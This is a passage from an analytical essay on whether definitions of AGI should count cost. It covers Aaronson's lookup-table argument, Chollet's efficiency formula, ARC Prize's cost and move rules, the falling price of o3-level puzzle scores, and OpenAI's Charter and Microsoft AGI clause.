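This machine is absurd because of the size of its lookup table, but a definition based purely on ability would have to accept it. Morris and colleagues explicitly tell us to judge capabilities, not processes. The speed tests in *A Definition of AGI* might not exclude the machine either, because in principle it needs only one lookup per reply.

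Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, works with a table that lists every possible history of a conversation, each with the reply that a person would give next. A computer stores text as bits, which are either 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible histories:

possible histories of *n* bits = 2ⁿ

Ten bits give 1,024 possible histories, and twenty give about a million. Aaronson generously assumes that two people would exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one decided that the other was conscious. A table for conversations of that length would need 2 to the power of 10²⁰ entries, a number with about 30 billion billion digits. He cites an estimate from cosmology that no observable process can involve more than about 10¹²² bits.

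The table reaches that limit by 406 bits, when it has more than 10¹²² entries. At five bits per character, which allows for the alphabet, spaces and a little punctuation, 406 bits is about 81 characters, or one ordinary sentence.

Leaving out the nonsense wouldn't help much. Suppose the person talking to the machine has only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn. After 41 remarks there are 10¹²³ possible conversations, which is again too many.

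But the table is finite, so a program that passes the test exists in the mathematical sense. Aaronson uses this against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can do things that no computer can. Anyone who claims that a machine could never pass the Turing test has to argue that it would need too much time, memory or code, because the table would pass if resources were unlimited. In that sense, resource limits are part of the question of what machines can do.

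Some philosophers go further and treat efficiency as evidence of a mind. They argue that a program small enough to exist can't have stored all the answers, so if it can hold the same conversations as the table, it must contain something like concepts, learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but says he is reluctant to take a position on it.

### Does the objection justify a human price?

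The lookup table shows that "at any cost" can't literally mean any cost. A sensible definition would at least require that the machine could physically exist, but that is much weaker than requiring it to be as cheap as a person.

A machine that costs a thousand times as much as the worker it matches would match the worker's cost after about ten halvings in price. If computing costs fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that would take about five years. Even the ten-billion-dollar machine, at 50,000 times the cost of a worker, is only about 16 halvings away. The lookup table, by contrast, grows about a thousandfold when the conversation gets two characters longer, and it would not fit in the universe however cheap chips became.

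Aaronson separates these two kinds of difference. He argues that the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book is so large that it amounts to a difference in kind. He thinks smaller gaps, such as one program taking twice as many steps as another, depend too much on the details of technology to have much philosophical meaning. A thousandfold price gap is much larger than twofold, but price gaps also depend on the technology and the market, as the bookkeeping case showed. His argument gives no reason to think that a machine with such a price gap lacks human-level ability.

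His argument fits better with a different cost condition, one that limits how fast the cost grows as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI costs one cent for a one-minute task, and the cost doubles with every additional minute. It would be cheaper than a person who earns $100 an hour for any task of up to 11 minutes, but a half-hour task would cost more than $5 million and an hour-long one more than $5 quadrillion. On short tasks this AI would pass a test that required it to cost no more than a person, even though its costs grow in the same way as the lookup table's. An AI that always cost a thousand times the human wage would fail that test on every task, but it could still do a full day's work.

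## ARC Prize's efficiency rules

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence that counts some resources but not money. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game and can probably learn many other things, but a chess program may be unable to do anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

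ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, has based a series of tests and contests on this definition. Its rules measure two other things, the money a system spends and the number of moves it makes.

### How the definition works

Chollet's full formula averages over a chosen range of tasks, such as those that humans can learn, and gives more weight to the tasks we value more. In simplified form, each task contributes:

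skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Skill is how well the system does on new examples of the task once it has finished learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the system has to go beyond what it has already seen, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Priors are what the system knew about the task before it started, as a share of the information in a working solution.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while it learns, measured in the same way.

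Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. In one of Chollet's examples, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but the test number, −0.1, is also true. A system that remembered both examples and copied the label of the closer one would have got it right. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the simplest rule for the training examples fails on the test.

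Suppose two systems both reach 80% skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. System A needs experience of 0.1 to get there, and system B needs 0.7:

A: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2

B: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5

A is four times as intelligent as B on this task, although they would score the same on a test of skill. That ratio would not change if A had used $1,000 of computation and B only ten cents. Chollet says others could add computation, time or energy to the formula, and he expected these to matter in some applications. He left them out because he thought efficient use of information was the most useful thing for AI researchers to work on at the time.

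The formula also gives Block's lookup table a score of zero, whatever its size or price, because a machine that starts with every answer does not need to generalise.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result, and no general method exists for finding that program. He also considers it impractical to measure all of a system's prior knowledge. He advises comparing systems that start with similar knowledge to see which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill.

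Some critics question the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. Chollet presents his definition as a useful goal for research, not as a full account of that idea, and says that many other definitions may be valid.

### The puzzles

Chollet published the definition with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to slide one shape until it touches another. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to draw the second, with every square correct.

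The design follows the formula closely. Three examples provide little experience. The puzzles require only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, such as the idea that objects persist, so humans and machines can start with similar priors. And because each puzzle has its own rule, memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much with new ones. Aguilera Briones objects that a definition so closely tied to one class of puzzle may measure a talent for that class instead of general intelligence.

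In March 2025 ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, after testing it on more than 400 people. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts, and the average score was 60%.

### A price beside every score

Since that release, ARC Prize has published the cost per task next to every score. ARC Prize (2025) argued that brute-force search could eventually solve the puzzles with unlimited time and resources, but that this would not be true intelligence. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, had already scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize called cost a starting point for measuring efficiency and chose it as the most direct way to compare humans and AI.

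The foundation's public leaderboard shows costs for readers to weigh, but its prize contest limits them. Contest entries run on the hardware of Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, and have no internet access, so they can't use commercial models such as OpenAI's. In 2025 each entry got about $50 worth of computing for 120 private puzzles, or about $0.42 per puzzle. The $700,000 grand prize required a score of at least 85% on those puzzles.

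ARC Prize's archived contest page also values the computing at $50, but it says the grand prize required "an approximate $2.5/task efficiency". At that rate, 120 puzzles would cost $300, six times what an entry could spend. The $50 must have been the effective limit because the hardware imposed it. The page doesn't explain the $2.50 figure. It falls within ARC Prize's estimate of what a person costs, so it may have been a rough human price that nobody reconciled with the hardware limit.

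The limit may have been even lower than $0.42 per puzzle. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Nicky Case and Nora Danger describe running their program on all 240 of the contest's hidden puzzles, of which 120 decide the prizes and 120 are for the provisional rankings. If the $50 had to cover both sets, the limit was about $0.21 per puzzle.

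### What a human costs

ARC Prize puts the human cost at $17 per task, based on what it paid its testers, who each received between $115 and $150 for turning up, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved. The foundation believes people could probably do the work for as little as $2 to $5 per task.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about five minutes on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. At that pace, $17 a puzzle works out to $204 an hour, and $2 to $5 a puzzle to between $24 and $60 an hour. At the $100 an hour that AI Impacts uses for human earnings, a puzzle would cost a little over $8. The human cost used in the comparison can therefore vary more than eightfold, from $2 to $17 a puzzle.

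The first leaderboard also listed the same $17 cost for the average tester's score of 60% and a human panel's score of 100%. The panel got credit for a puzzle if at least two people solved it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each puzzle. If $17 is the cost of one person's attempt, as it appears to be, the panel's score cost between $34 and $170 per puzzle.

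The contest is strict by any of these figures. Its budget of $0.42 per puzzle is a fortieth of $17 and about a fifth of $2, and its 85% threshold is far above the average tester's score. An AI that matched the average tester's score and cost would fall far short of winning the grand prize.

### The 2025 and 2026 contests

Nobody reached 85% in 2025. The best entry, from a team at the chip company Nvidia called NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. If the $50 did cover 240 puzzles, NVARC used about $48 of it.

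Commercial models did better on the public leaderboard, which allowed more spending. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. Poetiq, another developer, then raised the score to 54% with software that has the model repeatedly check and revise its answers.

| | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
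| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| Average human tester | 60% | $17 | $28 |

(The last column divides the cost per task by the score. The contest and the leaderboard use different puzzles, which ARC Prize chose to be equally hard.)

NVARC produced correct answers far more cheaply than people, but it failed three-quarters of the puzzles. Gemini with Poetiq's software came close to the average tester's score at nearly twice the reported human price, or 6 to 15 times the foundation's lower estimate of that price. So by late 2025 AI was approaching average human performance on these puzzles, but was much further from it when cost was counted. Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that closing the remaining accuracy gap was mainly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas.

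ARC Prize is accepting entries to its 2026 contest until 2 November and plans to announce the results on 4 December. ARC Prize (2026) has guaranteed the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize to the best open-source solution, so winning it no longer requires a score of 85%.

Case and Danger scored 31.53% in the provisional rankings by combining NVARC's 2025 system with their own program, which contains no neural network. On its own, their program solved 13% of a public set of puzzles for $0.000035 each, less than a five-thousandth of NVARC's cost. Neither result comes from the private puzzles that will decide the contest.

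### Counting moves

In March 2026 the foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small turn-based video games. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and how to win. What matters is action efficiency, or how many moves a system needs compared with a human. For each level that the AI completes:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

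If a human needs 10 moves and an AI needs 100, the AI scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. If the AI needs 20, it scores 25%. Without the squaring, those scores would be 10% and 50%, and ARC Prize thought 50% was too generous for a system that used twice as many moves as a person.

The "human" in the formula is roughly the middle performer. Ten members of the public play each game for the first time, and the foundation ranks those who finish a level by the number of moves they took. If four or five finish, it uses the third-place player. Later levels count for more, so an AI that completes only the first three of five levels can score at most 40% for that game, however few moves it makes.

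*ARC-AGI-3* caps the score on each level so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. The text gives the cap as 115%, but the formula squares a ratio capped at 1.15, which would allow about 132%. Either way, no game can contribute more than 100%.

ARC Prize has already changed the rules once. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that, at launch, ARC Prize compared the AI with the second-best of the ten players and gave it no credit for beating that player. By April, ARC Prize had switched to the middle performer and the higher cap. Over the same period, the published score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%.

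*ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, and presents the number of moves as a single measure of all four. Computation inside the model doesn't count as a move, so in practice the number of moves measures how much a system explores and leaves out most of the resources it uses for thinking.

Money still affects the test indirectly. Running a leading model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops an AI on any level once it has made five times as many moves as the median human. In the example above, an official test would probably have ended at around 50 moves, before the AI reached 100.

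The leaderboard also still shows cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports $26,000 for that model's main run in September 2026, or about $470 for each of the 55 games in the set. Human testers got through about nine games per session and earned $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. That comes to $18 to $21 per game if they solved them all.

### Learning, moves and money

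ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. It names two resources that such a system should use efficiently, prior knowledge and experience, and does not mention price. How well do the number of moves and the money spent measure the use of those two resources?

The number of moves a player needs is a better proxy for learning efficiency than cost is. Every move in an unfamiliar game reveals something about how it works, so a player who needs fewer moves has usually learned from less experience. Chollet and colleagues treat action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. But the number of moves also depends on how well a player plans after working out the rules, and it doesn't account for what the player already knew. An AI that had practised on thousands of similar games might need few moves because it had little left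 to learn.

ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping most of the games secret and making them unlike the public ones. It also keeps systems built specifically for the test off its official leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-3* illustrates the reason with a harness that researchers at Duke University designed using a few of the public games. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model can remember and do between moves. With this one, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0% on another. Much of the skill in the first game seems to have come from the researchers.

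Monetary cost is further from what Chollet defined. Gemini 3 Pro gets about three examples per puzzle with or without Poetiq's software, but it solves more puzzles with the software, at about 22 times the cost per correct answer. By Chollet's formula, the combined system is more intelligent unless the software also supplies a lot of extra knowledge about the puzzles. It uses examples more efficiently but money less efficiently, because more computation can make up for having few examples.

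A system can also be cheap to run because it did most of its learning beforehand. NVARC relied heavily on synthetic data, which is training material generated by a computer. Its $0.20 per puzzle covers the computing during the contest but not creating that data or training on it. Chollet warned in 2019 that a good test shouldn't let developers get a high score by using unlimited training data, and the contest's budget doesn't prevent this.

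CompressARC, a program that won third prize for its research paper in the same contest as NVARC, trains from scratch on each puzzle, using only that puzzle's examples. It scores 4% on ARC-AGI-2, a sixth of NVARC's score. But if NVARC had more than six times as much prior knowledge and experience, and the difficulty was the same for both, CompressARC would be the more intelligent system on the simplified formula. Nobody has measured whether these conditions hold, and we can't work it out from the prices.

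Cost per task also does not measure how much a large commercial model was helped by any ARC material in its training data. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. The model still used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, correctly treating 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

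Price differences are therefore not direct evidence about learning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand, and treats this as confirmation of Chollet's view. The gaps show that accuracy alone leaves out something important, but not which system learned from less.

### The case for dollars

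ARC Prize's choice is easier to defend as a practical compromise. Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, and Grace found that estimates of how much computation a human brain does are very uncertain. But the foundation can find out what it paid its testers and what it paid for a model. Cost also reveals brute force, which was the original worry. If two systems get the same score but one needs a thousand times as much computing, it will cost far more to run.

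Learning from little data can also make a system cheap. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small model from scratch on the original puzzles in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The 67 cents includes training, so it is a better guide to learning efficiency than a price that covers only the final answers. Vakde advises anyone interested in data efficiency to ignore large language models and systems that rely on large amounts of synthetic data.

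One objection is that a price also reflects the hardware and the seller's profit margin, so it can change while the system stays the same, as in the bookkeeping example. The first leaderboard's figure of $200 per task for OpenAI's o1-pro was an estimate that relied on the company's pricing.

This is less of a problem in the Kaggle contest, where everyone uses the same machines and no vendor sets a price for each answer. But falling computing costs loosen the limit. If the cost of a fixed workload fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a system that costs $31 per puzzle would fit within a $0.42 budget after a little over three years, without learning any more efficiently.

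Reporting cost is easier to justify than limiting it, because readers can decide for themselves how much it matters. Chollet seems to take this view of commercial models. When OpenAI used its own settings to get a higher score on ARC-AGI-3, he called general-purpose settings acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

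A cost limit can exclude a system that meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI, or admit one that doesn't. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person but cost $1,000 per puzzle would be AGI by that definition, yet it could never have won the 2025 grand prize. A cheap program trained on millions of similar puzzles could have won without being close to AGI.

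## OpenAI's o3: a human-level score at a high price

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that an early, unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Language models had done badly on them until then, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. The new model, now known as o3-preview, wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered.

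ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs of o3-preview on 400 public puzzles and 100 "semi-private" ones, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished for testing commercial models. In the cheaper run, the model made six attempts, or samples, at each puzzle before settling on an answer. In the other, it made 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation.

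| Samples per puzzle | Semi-private score | Public score | Tokens per semi-private puzzle | Minutes per semi-private puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | 335,000 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 57 million | 13.8 |

(A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word.)

ARC Prize could only guess how o3-preview used 57 million tokens. It thought the model searched through many possible chains of reasoning, presumably using another model to evaluate which ones were promising.

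Whether 87.5% is a human-level score depends on which people o3-preview is compared with. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the harder puzzles, says o3-preview passed the "nominal human baseline". But it also reports that two people who tried the contest's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that ARC Prize had never properly tested people on those puzzles. The expensive run also failed about 9% of the public puzzles, which ARC Prize called straightforward for humans. So even at the highest spending anyone tried, o3-preview hadn't quite matched a careful person.

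### What the expensive run cost

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so it had no price. The published estimates rely on what OpenAI charged for other models.

*OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reports that the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, which is about $17 per puzzle, or $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize gave no price for the expensive run, so Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 and got about $1.15 million, or $2,900 per puzzle.

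In March 2025 ARC Prize began basing its estimate on the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which was ten times as high as the price it had used before. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported that the estimate rose from around $3,000 to nearly $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, and the estimate fell to $4,560.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
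|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | about $34,000 |
| May 2025 (*ARC-AGI-2*) | not stated | $200 | $20,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

(The March figures, and the $20 in the first row, multiply the token counts for the semi-private puzzles by the price per token.)

The $20,000 estimate is hard to reproduce, since 172 times $200 is $34,400. It does fall within the range of the others.

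All of these figures are far above what a person costs. ARC Prize said it had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so the expensive run cost between 600 and 6,800 times as much per puzzle. Even at the low December 2025 price, the extra samples cost about $453,000 and solved about 12 more of the 100 semi-private puzzles, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle.

### Why it couldn't win the prize

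The grand prize required a score of 85%, which o3-preview had beaten. But ARC Prize reserved the prize for efficient, open-source programs, and o3-preview was neither. Its score also came from the semi-private puzzles, while the contest uses a separate private set. The expensive run cost $4,560 per puzzle, about 11,000 times the $0.42 that contestants could spend the following year.

ARC Prize's public leaderboard allowed up to $10,000 per run, so the cheaper run qualified and took first place with 75.7%. But at the price ARC Prize adopted three months later, the semi-private puzzles alone would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit. At the December 2025 price they cost $2,680, which is within the limit. The result's eligibility therefore depended on which OpenAI price list ARC Prize used.

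The efficiency rules were meant to exclude brute force, and ARC-AGI-1 was fairly vulnerable to it. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, entrants in the 2020 contest relied mostly on brute-force search and together solved 49% of the private puzzles. By late 2024, a large combination of cheap contest programs could reach 81%. ARC Prize denied that o3-preview had reached its score by brute force, arguing that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 that far. This seems right for the first 76%, which took only six samples, but is less clear for the last 12 points, which took another thousand.

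### Was o3 AGI?

Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's report on the result, said he didn't think o3 was AGI yet. The model still failed some very easy puzzles, and early tests suggested it would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95%. He suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

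None of this depends on price, and Chollet would presumably have given the same verdict if the run had cost ten cents. He said that o3-preview wasn't economical yet, but he treated that as a separate problem that would probably go away.

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, and the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that day, "I think it is AGI, seriously." In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he told readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks, and he didn't expect AGI to change society quickly, because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quotes his follow-up, where he said that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics and that he didn't mind if people preferred not to call it AGI.

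But Cowen was using a different model from o3-preview, which had scored 87.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the public o3 used less computation per question and that OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, but said it hadn't trained the public version on ARC directly.

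The public version did much worse. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at both. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, getting 82% of those right, but ARC Prize excluded the result because the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier. The foundation published these results six days after Cowen's post, under the words "AGI remains unsolved". It didn't mention him, but the results can be read as a reply to his post.

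o3-preview came close to human accuracy on these puzzles but was far too expensive. The public o3 was far less accurate, but it cost between $1.22 and $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, well below the $17 that ARC Prize gives for a person. A cost condition therefore does little to undermine Cowen's claim. The claim's weakness is the public model's ability, and o3-preview's score doesn't help, because it came from a different model at a price that nobody would have paid for ordinary questions.

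Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called the argument "half-assed". Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, took a middle position, which Willison (2025) quotes. He didn't know whether o3 was AGI, but thought people could credibly see it as a "Jagged AGI", superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others, so that it often takes a human expert to work out which are which. A price per answer leaves out the cost of paying that expert.

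### How quickly the price fell

In December 2024, ARC Prize told people to plan for o3's abilities to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline". That change took about a year on these puzzles.

By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had matched the 87.5% score. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) presumed that this cost about $44 per puzzle. In December OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* compares that cost with the roughly $4,500 needed to score 88% a year earlier. In early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% for $0.52. Around the middle of the year, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% for $0.67 at one setting and 92.5% for $2.33 at another.

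| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $3,000 to $34,000 (estimates) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | $44 (estimate) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.0% | $0.67 |

In December 2025, the price of matching or beating o3-preview's score thus fell below $17, ARC Prize's later figure for a human. By early 2026 at the latest, it had also fallen below the $5 that the foundation originally paid people.

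The price per puzzle probably fell below $0.42, the contest limit, at some point in 2026, but it is harder to say exactly when. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still slightly above the limit. In July 2026 The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described that model's cost per puzzle as "negligible" at a score above 90%, which suggests but doesn't prove that it was under the limit. AnotherWrapper, a site that lists benchmark scores beside token prices, lists a score of 98.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google released that model in September 2026 and charges between a quarter and a third as much per token for it as for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it used as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would cost about $0.15 per puzzle, and it would have to use almost three times as many to go over $0.42.

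Most of the drop came from using fewer tokens. AnotherWrapper lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at $15 per million output tokens, so $0.52 buys at most about 35,000. Each of o3-preview's 1,024 samples averaged about 56,000. Compared with the $4,560 estimate, the price per token fell about fivefold, while the number of tokens fell by a factor of roughly 1,600 because the newer model hardly needed the search.

### A formula for the delay

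How long should we expect to wait between an expensive demonstration and a machine that does the same thing at a human price? Suppose the price falls by the same factor every year. After *t* years the original price has been divided by that factor *t* times, and the wait ends when this has cancelled out the price gap:

(yearly factor)ᵗ = price gap

Taking logarithms gives:

years = ln(price gap) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

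The $20,000 estimate is about 1,176 times the human price of $17. If the price falls fivefold a year, it would reach $17 in 4.4 years (ln 1,176 / ln 5 = 7.07 / 1.61). At tenfold a year it would take 3.1 years, and at fiftyfold, 1.8 years.

| Starting price | Target price | 5× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,560 | $17 | 3.5 years | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| $20,000 | $17 | 4.4 years | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |
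| $34,000 | $17 | 4.7 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| $20,000 | $5 | 5.2 years | 3.6 years | 2.1 years |
| $20,000 | $0.42 | 6.7 years | 4.7 years | 2.8 years |

Because the date depends on the logarithm of the price, it changes little with the price estimate used. The estimates of $4,560 and $34,000 differ more than sevenfold, but switching between them moves the date by little more than a year, even at the slowest rate of decline. Whether prices fall fivefold or fiftyfold matters much more.

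The price fell below $17 in about one year, sooner than any of these predictions. It dropped from $20,000 to $11.64, a factor of about 1,700, or about 390 when measured from $4,560. Someone who applied the fivefold rate in December 2024 would have expected puzzle-solving at a human price in the spring of 2029.

So for this test, a cost condition delayed the human-level date by roughly a year. If we count only systems that match the two best human testers, who scored 97% and 98%, the condition may not have delayed the date at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the first model in the table to score that high, and it was already far cheaper than a person.

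### Why other tasks may not follow

The formula describes how the price of a fixed ability falls, but o3-preview, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are different models, and the later ones may well have been better at reasoning in general. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 provide some evidence for this. The public o3 scored under 3%, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

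The models may also have become more familiar with this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) believes that recent models have in effect overfitted to both sets of puzzles, meaning that they learned so much from similar public examples that the hidden ones no longer test them properly. It couldn't tell whether the companies did this on purpose or how much it raised the scores. If familiarity explains a large part of the improvement, the price fell partly because the puzzles became easier for these models, and a task with no public examples might stay expensive for longer. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 30% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although newer models have since done better on those games.

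AI companies also had an unusually strong incentive to do well on ARC-AGI at a reasonable price, because by the end of 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were all reporting their scores on it when they released models. Few companies compete publicly on the cost of tasks such as processing insurance claims.

The starting price is an estimate based on another model's price, and the final price is what companies charged their customers. Neither is what the computing cost the company. This difference can't explain most of such a large drop, but it does mean that we shouldn't take 390 or 1,700 as a measurement of how fast AI gets cheaper.

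Solving a puzzle also differs greatly from doing a job. An ARC puzzle contains everything the solver needs, has one correct answer and usually takes a person a few minutes at most. In December 2025, ARC Prize thought that AI could reliably automate tasks where the model already has knowledge of the field and its answers can be checked, but that many, perhaps most, of the problems AI might automate were still too expensive to be worth automating. Methods designed for ARC puzzles may not help with those problems. The Decoder reports that when Poetiq announced a score of 75% on ARC-AGI-2, an observer objected that its approach was specific to ARC and might not work elsewhere.

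## OpenAI's definition, its Microsoft contract and the claim for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about paid work, which makes price harder to ignore, but it doesn't mention cost. Whether it includes a cost condition depends on what "outperform" means.

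In ordinary English, "outperform" probably doesn't imply a lower cost. A surgeon whose patients recover better than her colleagues' patients outperforms those colleagues even if she charges twice as much. "Economically valuable" means that people are willing to pay for the work, and doesn't limit what the machine may cost. AI Impacts had used the words "more cheaply" in its survey two years earlier, so OpenAI could have borrowed them if it wanted a price condition.

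In favor of the other reading, performance at work often means results for the money. Suppose an AI drafts a better contract than a lawyer but costs $5,000, while the lawyer charges $1,000. A firm that used the AI for routine agreements would probably lose money. If the Charter singles out economically valuable work because OpenAI cares about effects on the economy, an AI that nobody can afford to employ seems to fall outside what the definition was meant to cover.

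Aguilera Briones finds that the Charter names a concrete comparison, the human worker in an occupation, but doesn't specify cost, quality, time, supervision or the exact occupations. The requirement that the system be highly autonomous limits one kind of expense. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, takes this to mean that the system can work without a human directing every action. An AI that needed a lawyer to guide it through each contract wouldn't be highly autonomous, so a system that meets the definition couldn't have a large hidden cost in lawyers' time. The Charter sets no similar limit on computing costs. The most natural reading is therefore that the system must reach human level at most paid work, at any cost.

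### When AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights

OpenAI's definition of AGI had legal consequences because, under an agreement with Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this clause through the companies' public statements.

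The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI. The definition is the Charter's wording in the singular, so the contract at first set no price for AGI.

That changed in 2023, according to the technology news outlet The Information. Its December 2024 report, which Willison quotes, describes an agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the profit requirement as an addition to the older test of outperforming humans. If so, a very profitable but narrow system wouldn't have qualified.

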